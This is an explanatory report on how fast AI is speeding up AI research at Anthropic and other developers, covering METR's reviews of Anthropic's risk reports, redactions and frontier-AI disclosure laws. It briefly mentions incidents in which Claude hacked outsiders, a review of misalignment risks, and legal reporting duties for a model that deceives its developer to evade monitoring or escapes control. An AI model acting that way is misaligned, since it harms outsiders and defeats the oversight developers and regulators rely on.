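The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). It covers only merged code, which is code accepted into the company's shared codebase, so it leaves out drafts that engineers threw away. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google's earlier figure as a sign of how widely developers have adopted these tools.

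The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much a team's output has grown. For example, two teams might each have written 100 files of code a month by hand. If the first now writes 20 by hand and has AI write 80, while the second still writes 100 by hand and has AI add another 400, AI's share is 80% in both. Yet the first team produces no more code than before, and the second produces five times as much. The share also can't exceed 100%, so Anthropic's can rise by less than 20 more points, however fast its research goes.

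Counting total code avoids the ceiling but causes other problems. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate how much faster its researchers are, though he warns that others at METR disagree with him. A comment on his post applies Amdahl's law. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. If a company's code grows much more than that, either AI has also sped up the other work or much of the new code needs less thought. According to another comment, a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before.

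AI may also be doing only small jobs even when it writes a high share of the code. Naam estimates that models at Google reliably handle tasks of about nine minutes. They could still write most of the company's code, since programmers can break large programs into small pieces.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its code figure shows AI doing research alone. It writes in the same document that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

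### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of AI research, not only the code. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at AL4. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of the areas measured.

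If the work that Claude leads no longer took any human time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise, or larger, because AI also speeds up much of the remaining 74%, and the index can't be used to tell which.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. Only tasks that reached AL4 count, so a task that went from AL1 to AL3 added nothing to the 26%. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in ability could have raised them all to AL4 by August.

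Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the models always rate too high by the same amount, the reported level is too high but the trend is roughly right. If a newer model that rates differently made the later ratings, the trend could be wrong too. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI grade AI's work and the lack of a standard method that would let companies compare their results.

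People have extrapolated despite these problems. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published values would reach 100% around February 2028, but there is little reason to expect linear progress. The tasks that Claude doesn't yet lead probably include many of the hardest, such as deciding what to work on.

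Anthropic published other figures with the index. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, which shows heavy use but not what the work achieved. During one week in July, safety research received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, but about 12% of the part used for research done by AI. Anthropic calls both percentages conservative.

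Chan and colleagues think this kind of comparison is valuable because automation could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. They propose 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how a company splits its spending between staff and computing, and how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. They want so many because each has different weaknesses. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also found more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone.

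### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had one. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set the target, wrote the definition and took the measurements that showed it had met the target on time.

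The company's data suggest that its AI intern is unreliable. By October, its agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, which are shorter than the tasks in the definition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, the agents completed less than 18% of these tasks unaided. They could still be very useful, since OpenAI can run many of them at once and discard the failures. But outsiders can't tell from a yes-or-no milestone whether the company's research is now 10% or 100% faster.

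### Why people misjudge their own speed

An alternative is to ask staff how much faster they work with AI. The best-known reason to distrust their answers is an experiment by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. This made it unlikely that the AI tasks were systematically easier or harder than the others.

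Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They spent less time writing code with AI, but writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking the results took more time than they saved.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The models dated from early 2025, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer. In February 2026 METR reported that newer models make developers materially faster. It also found that its experiment no longer worked well, because some developers refused to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, rather than risk having to do them by hand.

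Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the experiment will find that AI has no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once. If three jobs each take an hour but all run during the same hour, timing each job separately misses most of the benefit. METR has started looking at other methods, such as using software to analyse records of what coding agents did.

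In 2025, people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them. That finding about their judgement may still hold even if the finding about AI's effect no longer does. Later claims of a speed-up are therefore weak evidence of its size, though they are not necessarily too high.

*wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes someone reacting to an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of Claude reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. Answers of 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.5 and 8, for instance, have a median of 2 and a mean of about 3.2. The person quoted suspected that the numbers were inflated, and added that if they were accurate, even AI 2027 had underestimated progress. Another commenter didn't believe the numbers and cited METR's experiment.

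Even if staff accurately report how much AI raises their own productivity, that figure doesn't measure how much it speeds up the company's research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at the leading companies that use it best, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work of finding better training methods, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If the share is 70% and AI makes methods improve 25% faster, overall progress is 17.5% faster. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was much higher, but it wasn't based mainly on what staff thought of their own productivity.

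### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

A company that seems close to automating its research is attractive to investors. Anthropic was preparing its stock offering the same month METR reported it was progressing twice as fast. Ambitious researchers may want to work wherever progress is fastest, and lawmakers may listen more closely to a company whose technology seems momentous. Anthropic had something to gain from lawmakers' attention because it had given Congress a draft bill that would have replaced parts of state AI law.

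Redwood Research published a detailed case that Anthropic's public forecasts were too bold. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and the post's author expected this to be clearly proved wrong by the middle of that year. He also found it hard to tell how confident the company was, because some statements used phrases such as "we expect", which suggested a probability above 50%, while others said only that such AI "could" arrive. Such loose wording lets a company impress people with a forecast now and defend it later if it fails. He still expected rapid change, and thought AI might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027.

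Developers also have reasons to understate their progress. Evidence of fast progress can alarm the public, reveal to rivals which methods are worth copying, and commit the company to responding. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, including one for the automation of AI research, that are meant to prompt stronger precautions. Anthropic would have to take those precautions, and it also judges whether it has crossed a threshold.

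Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the version that took effect in February 2026, concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic did change it within months. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. A flexible threshold gives a company less reason to fudge its measurements, since crossing it has milder consequences, but it also makes the company's statement that it hasn't crossed the threshold less informative.

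Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' November report and the policy and thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". He doesn't think insiders were hiding how fast things were moving, since they had been warning about it loudly in public. However, insiders can be frank in public warnings and still be cautious in a formal report, because a chief executive who writes an essay about danger doesn't have to state whether the company has crossed a threshold.

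Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has repeatedly done things that cost it money. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. He thinks it probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also lists the company's long, detailed reports as costly efforts to inform the public.

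Such sacrifices are good evidence that a company cares about more than revenue, but weaker evidence that its estimates are right, because sincere people can be wrong about their own work, as METR's programmers were. They can also describe their mistakes too favourably. Calvin had criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that misconfigured tests, rather than misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

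Some claims depend almost entirely on the company's word. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's jump in capability. The company was confident that human research had produced the gains it could identify, without significant help from AI. It said its most direct evidence came from interviewing the people involved, and admitted that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Those people were judging the source of their own success, and the conclusion suited Anthropic because its threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. The claim has some support from METR, whose team later thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

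### What METR found in the February report

In a risk report, a company argues that the dangers of its models are acceptable. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR, including an internal review of the report.

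METR published its review in May and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's case on automated research had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do. According to METR, the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was flawed. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, as many as one in six of all staff could plausibly think otherwise. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

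Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". This error favoured the company's conclusion, and it mattered more because the survey had only 16 respondents. METR's more important objection was to the argument itself, which concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before that. A model could double the whole team's pace even if no employee would call it a replacement for a researcher.

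METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. But by May it had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any important field. The lack of such reports was evidence only because the model had been out for months. Someone judging a new model before release would have had to rely much more on the survey.

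Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes, but it recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

### Two versions of the August report

METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), a company founder's account of METR's findings, quotes both. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of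 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A year of progress at the old pace takes six months at a factor of 2, about three days longer at 1.97, and more than nine months at 1.3. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true at 1.97 and 1.3. The public sentence was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right, and someone who believed that 1.97 was probably too high could have written it honestly. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was about whether the true factor was above or below 2, both of which readers needed to know to decide whether to worry.

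METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so a low present risk is no reason to withhold one.

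METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic let it read the private version. METR had less access when it separately reviewed the same report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to stop its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The right to stop publication still matters, because readers are unlikely to learn much from a review that a company has stopped.

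McCandlish gave Anthropic's main reply to the November findings. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its scaling policy. He defended the redactions at length but did not explain why the public version of the August report gave a less complete picture than the private one.

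## What did METR find when it examined Anthropic's internal evidence?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff effort at about two and a half full-time jobs. As usual, METR took no payment, and it used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

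METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the data it saw included scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, the efficiency of training methods over time, staff numbers, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

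Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and helped it collect and analyse data. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration. The drawback was that the people best able to explain the data also worked for the company under review. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results instead of running its own tests.

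METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR controlled its conclusions and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's summary gives an idea of what was left.

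| Question | In the public version | Missing from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | The growth in benchmark scores and METR's overall estimate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| How much is due to AI? | METR's estimate of about 80%, with comments from staff | Separate figures for each stage of training |
| Will it continue? | METR's view that it saw no significant bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models |

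### The change in benchmark scores

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV quotes METR's plainer version of the result, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

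In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user reworked METR's chart and estimated the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, the earlier trend was roughly 15 points a year, and Anthropic gained about 14 more points in a year than it would have at its old pace.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

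A hypothetical test of 100 tasks shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose the best model solves the easiest 50 tasks at first, the easiest 70 a year later and the easiest 90 a year after that. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the model improved by the same amount each year. If their difficulty follows a bell curve, with many tasks of medium difficulty and few very hard ones, the 20 tasks gained in the second year cover a wider range of difficulty than the 20 gained in the first. The same results would then mean that the model improved 1.4 times as much in the second year as in the first.

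Saturation adds to the problem, because Anthropic's benchmarks have fewer and fewer tasks its newest models can't do. dprkay also suspects an index like this may tend to produce straight lines, since people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

### A single jump or a lasting change?

A company might make one unusually good model and then return to its old pace. If it has released only one model since the improvement, a one-time jump looks much the same as a lasting acceleration. The next table compares the two cases for an imaginary company that scored 150 in October 2025 and had an old pace of 15 points a year.

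| Months later | Old pace | Old pace plus a 7-point jump in spring | Lasting pace 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 157.5 | 164.5 | 164.3 |
| 9 | 161.3 | 168.3 | 171.4 |
| 12 | 165.0 | 172.0 | 178.5 |

The two explanations, a single jump and a lasting change, predict almost the same score after six months but differ by 6.5 points after a year. The unreleased models were so useful to METR because Anthropic finished training them as these predictions diverged, one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Their scores made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

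METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Using release dates for public models and training dates for private ones would have placed the private models too early on the chart and made progress look faster than it was.

The estimates rose as Anthropic and METR included newer models. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5.

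The trend may have both jumped and steepened. dprkay thinks Mythos Preview scored too far above Opus 4.7 for a steady trend alone to explain the gap. If there was a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times the old rate only recently.

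Two of the private models on the chart have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points than it shows.

### Why METR thinks the true figure is about two

METR's overall conclusion was a judgement based on both the redacted evidence and the AECI. Most of the staff on the project, though not all, thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

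uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces part of METR's report in German, gives METR's reasons to expect a lower number. Further progress usually takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing computing power. The article also lists reasons the estimate might be wrong in either direction. METR might have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to cases in which the AECI had grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. On the other hand, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, making its recent progress look more exceptional than it was.

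The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. This could partly reconcile METR's finding with Ramez Naam's more sceptical reading of the data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's models could be improving on benchmarks twice as fast without an equally large change in everyday work.

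### Why computing power isn't the explanation

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration in progress, though that would have been the simplest explanation.

Computing power still contributed to progress, so the speed-up in research methods could be larger than the speed-up in the scores. Suppose that, at the old pace of 15 points a year, bigger training runs and more data contributed 30%, or 4.5 points, and better methods contributed the other 10.5. If bigger training runs and more data still add 4.5 points a year and the total is now 28.5, better methods must be adding 24. That is 2.3 times as much as before, while the total is 1.9 times as much.

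METR's finding rules out faster growth in total training compute, but Anthropic's resources could have changed in other ways. A company can move computing power from one kind of training to another without making the total grow faster, and it can hire more people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and by dprkay's count, two of the 11 people quoted in the report mentioned it.

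METR's finding therefore weakens only part of Imas and Garicano's explanation that spending and other inputs had grown faster. Staff and inputs other than training compute remain possible causes. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but if it always grew that fast, it would help explain the earlier pace of progress better than the change in pace. Hiring could explain the change only if Anthropic hired faster than before or hired people who were much better than its earlier staff.

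### Where the 80% comes from

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Its interviews and the internal surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and Anthropic's use of AI had grown as the acceleration continued. The 80% refers only to October 2026 because METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

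The forecasters combined this 80% with an overall acceleration of 1.9 to get their figure of 1.7 for the speed-up from AI alone. Other combinations give very different results.

| Overall acceleration | AI's effect if it caused half the increase | AI's effect if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

In the top left cell, AI is a useful tool that saves the company about a month and a half on each year's worth of progress. In the bottom right cell, AI lets the company make a year's worth of progress in less than five months. METR's public evidence makes the middle of the table more likely than either corner, but it doesn't rule out either one.

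Anthropic's staff had no agreed view either of how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher favoured a different explanation, which the public report replaces with "redacted non-AI factor". METR knows what that factor is and could take it into account, but readers of the public report cannot.

AI was mostly helping people do research. METR found that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life", early indications that this might soon change.

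### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The most dramatic number in METR's report came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR's reasons included that people answered with little effort and that a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, researchers who went from 6 to 12 times as fast at half of their work would go only from 1.7 to 1.85 times as fast overall, so even a real doubling in the polls would have made little difference.

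AI may also lead people to do more work that is only slightly useful. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Presumably they had skipped the least promising ones. Similarly, in a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of respondents' work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

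Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All of the several economic models he tried implied that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which outsiders can't check. Even if it is, the result measures researchers' output, not the progress of AI models.

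### Did Anthropic only catch up?

METR also repeated its analysis with models from all developers and found an acceleration of 1.4 rather than 1.9. It offered two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep and 1.9 too high. Or competitors may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic had, so that their earlier scores rose faster than their real abilities. That would make the industry's earlier pace look too fast and 1.4 too low.

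*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more specific explanation. The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Looking at each company separately, the post finds that this change was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The two companies each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, so the industry as a whole never doubled its pace twice.

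Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused it. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the methods that lead to right answers. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same improvement arriving later. Anthropic's acceleration also appears in Epoch's ordinary index, even without unreleased models, contrary to Wildeford's claim that only the internal models reveal an acceleration.

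Epoch AI's research makes the comparison plausible. It found that on three of four measures, reasoning models had made a single jump and were also improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch can't isolate one cause even for 2024, because at about the same time developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question.

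Late adoption of reinforcement learning would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. By October 2026, METR thought AI had become the main cause. The AECI doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict a steeper line from late 2025. Records of how the training methods improved, and of who or what improved them, could help. METR saw much of this evidence, but its estimates of algorithmic progress are among the material Anthropic redacted.

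If AI is now the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other developers with similar models might expect a similar speed-up, unless they have already had it. If Anthropic sped up mainly by adopting a method that OpenAI already used, its acceleration is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere. METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show which of these applies to OpenAI or Google.

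### Will faster progress lead to still faster progress?

METR saw no sign that a lack of ideas, data or computing power would seriously slow Anthropic during the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of further acceleration, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

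AI's help with research can produce a lasting acceleration only if it grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose a new model makes researchers 30% faster, but the next improvement takes 20% more work. The pace of progress then rises by 8% (1.3 ÷ 1.2). If it takes 40% more work, the pace falls by 7% (1.3 ÷ 1.4).

METR's estimate that the pace has doubled includes neither of these figures for the next model, so it can't show whether the gains will compound. dprkay sees a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, but with so few models, the increases in slope could also be noise.

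Cost could become a bottleneck. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile for AI use doubled their spending between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. OpenAI's costs might be only a tenth of that, or $750, but three more doublings would bring them to $6,000 a day per researcher. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable. Researchers could learn to use AI more economically, which dprkay expects would delay the problem by perhaps a few months.

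### The argument over the redactions

McCandlish also cited safety when he warned about giving rivals a roadmap. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he said helping others go faster would increase the risks that worried METR. He called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still considering whether it had struck the right balance.

His argument is strongest for details of new training methods. If a rival could copy a method from METR's report, publishing the description would speed up the competition that Anthropic says should slow down. The argument is weaker if Buck Shlegeris is right to doubt that leading companies have many important secret methods. Outsiders can't judge how useful the redacted passages are without seeing them. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favor redaction, so its decision to redact is poor evidence of which mattered more.

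Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He wanted fewer redactions but would have accepted these if the alternative was no report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Brinsa objects that people outside the company learn so little, and so late, about models that may already be helping to build their successors. The Indian Express reports that some critics saw a contradiction between Anthropic's warnings about rapid progress and its own acceleration.

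METR shared part of the critics' concern. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", because others can't compare the hidden evidence with what they know from elsewhere. METR has shown some independence: in May it found that Anthropic's earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But METR could still make honest mistakes, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence they had seen. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

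## What must developers disclose, and who may look inside?

Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine its data. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed rules that require developers to disclose some of what they do, including a little about models they use only internally. None of these rules requires a developer to report how fast its models are improving.

### What the laws require

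| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | European regulators |
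| Models used only internally | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | General description of safety procedures |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Reports required even if the model is never released |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and release reports | Safety framework and release reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |

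The three state laws use almost the same definitions. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Operations used to refine a model later also count toward the threshold, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine would cross it, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

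California's law came first. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, which may be not at all.

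The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use go only to the state, and the public can't obtain them or the incident reports through a records request. From 2027, the state must publish a yearly overview of incidents with the companies' names removed, but the law doesn't require a similar overview of internal use.

The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A risk counts only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to mention this only if its own assessment treated the speedup as part of such a risk.

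The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of an unreleased model counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. However, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The revenue threshold creates a gap for companies that sell nothing. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product before superintelligence, might train a very powerful model while earning less than $500 million a year. Unless a company with enough revenue controlled it, it would not have to send California summaries of internal use.

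The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law but is stricter in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. They need the state's agreement to replace the three-monthly schedule with another reasonable one, while in California they only have to inform the state. Large developers must also register with the state and renew every two years.

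The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its 2025 revenue of about $20 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes.

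### The first compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage sets out how the audits would work. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials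 also receive only a redacted copy.

This gives auditors a legal right to see the evidence, which METR didn't have in 2026. But their main job is to check whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company that set lax thresholds and kept to them could pass. The audits may also start too late to detect the change that worries many forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, but the duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028.

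### Three gaps in the treatment of internal models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compares the California, New York and European rules and a proposed federal law. It finds three weaknesses in how the rules treat models that a company uses only internally.

The rules often leave unclear which internal models they cover. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". A model that writes code for its developer's next model is both a research project and a working tool. Toner and colleagues add that the act may not cover internal use outside the EU, which matters because several leading developers are American.

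The California and New York laws require companies to describe how they review a model's risks before they release it or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 20 researchers try a model in January, 200 use it in February, and by March it is running most of the company's experiments. The company could argue that extensive use began in any of those months.

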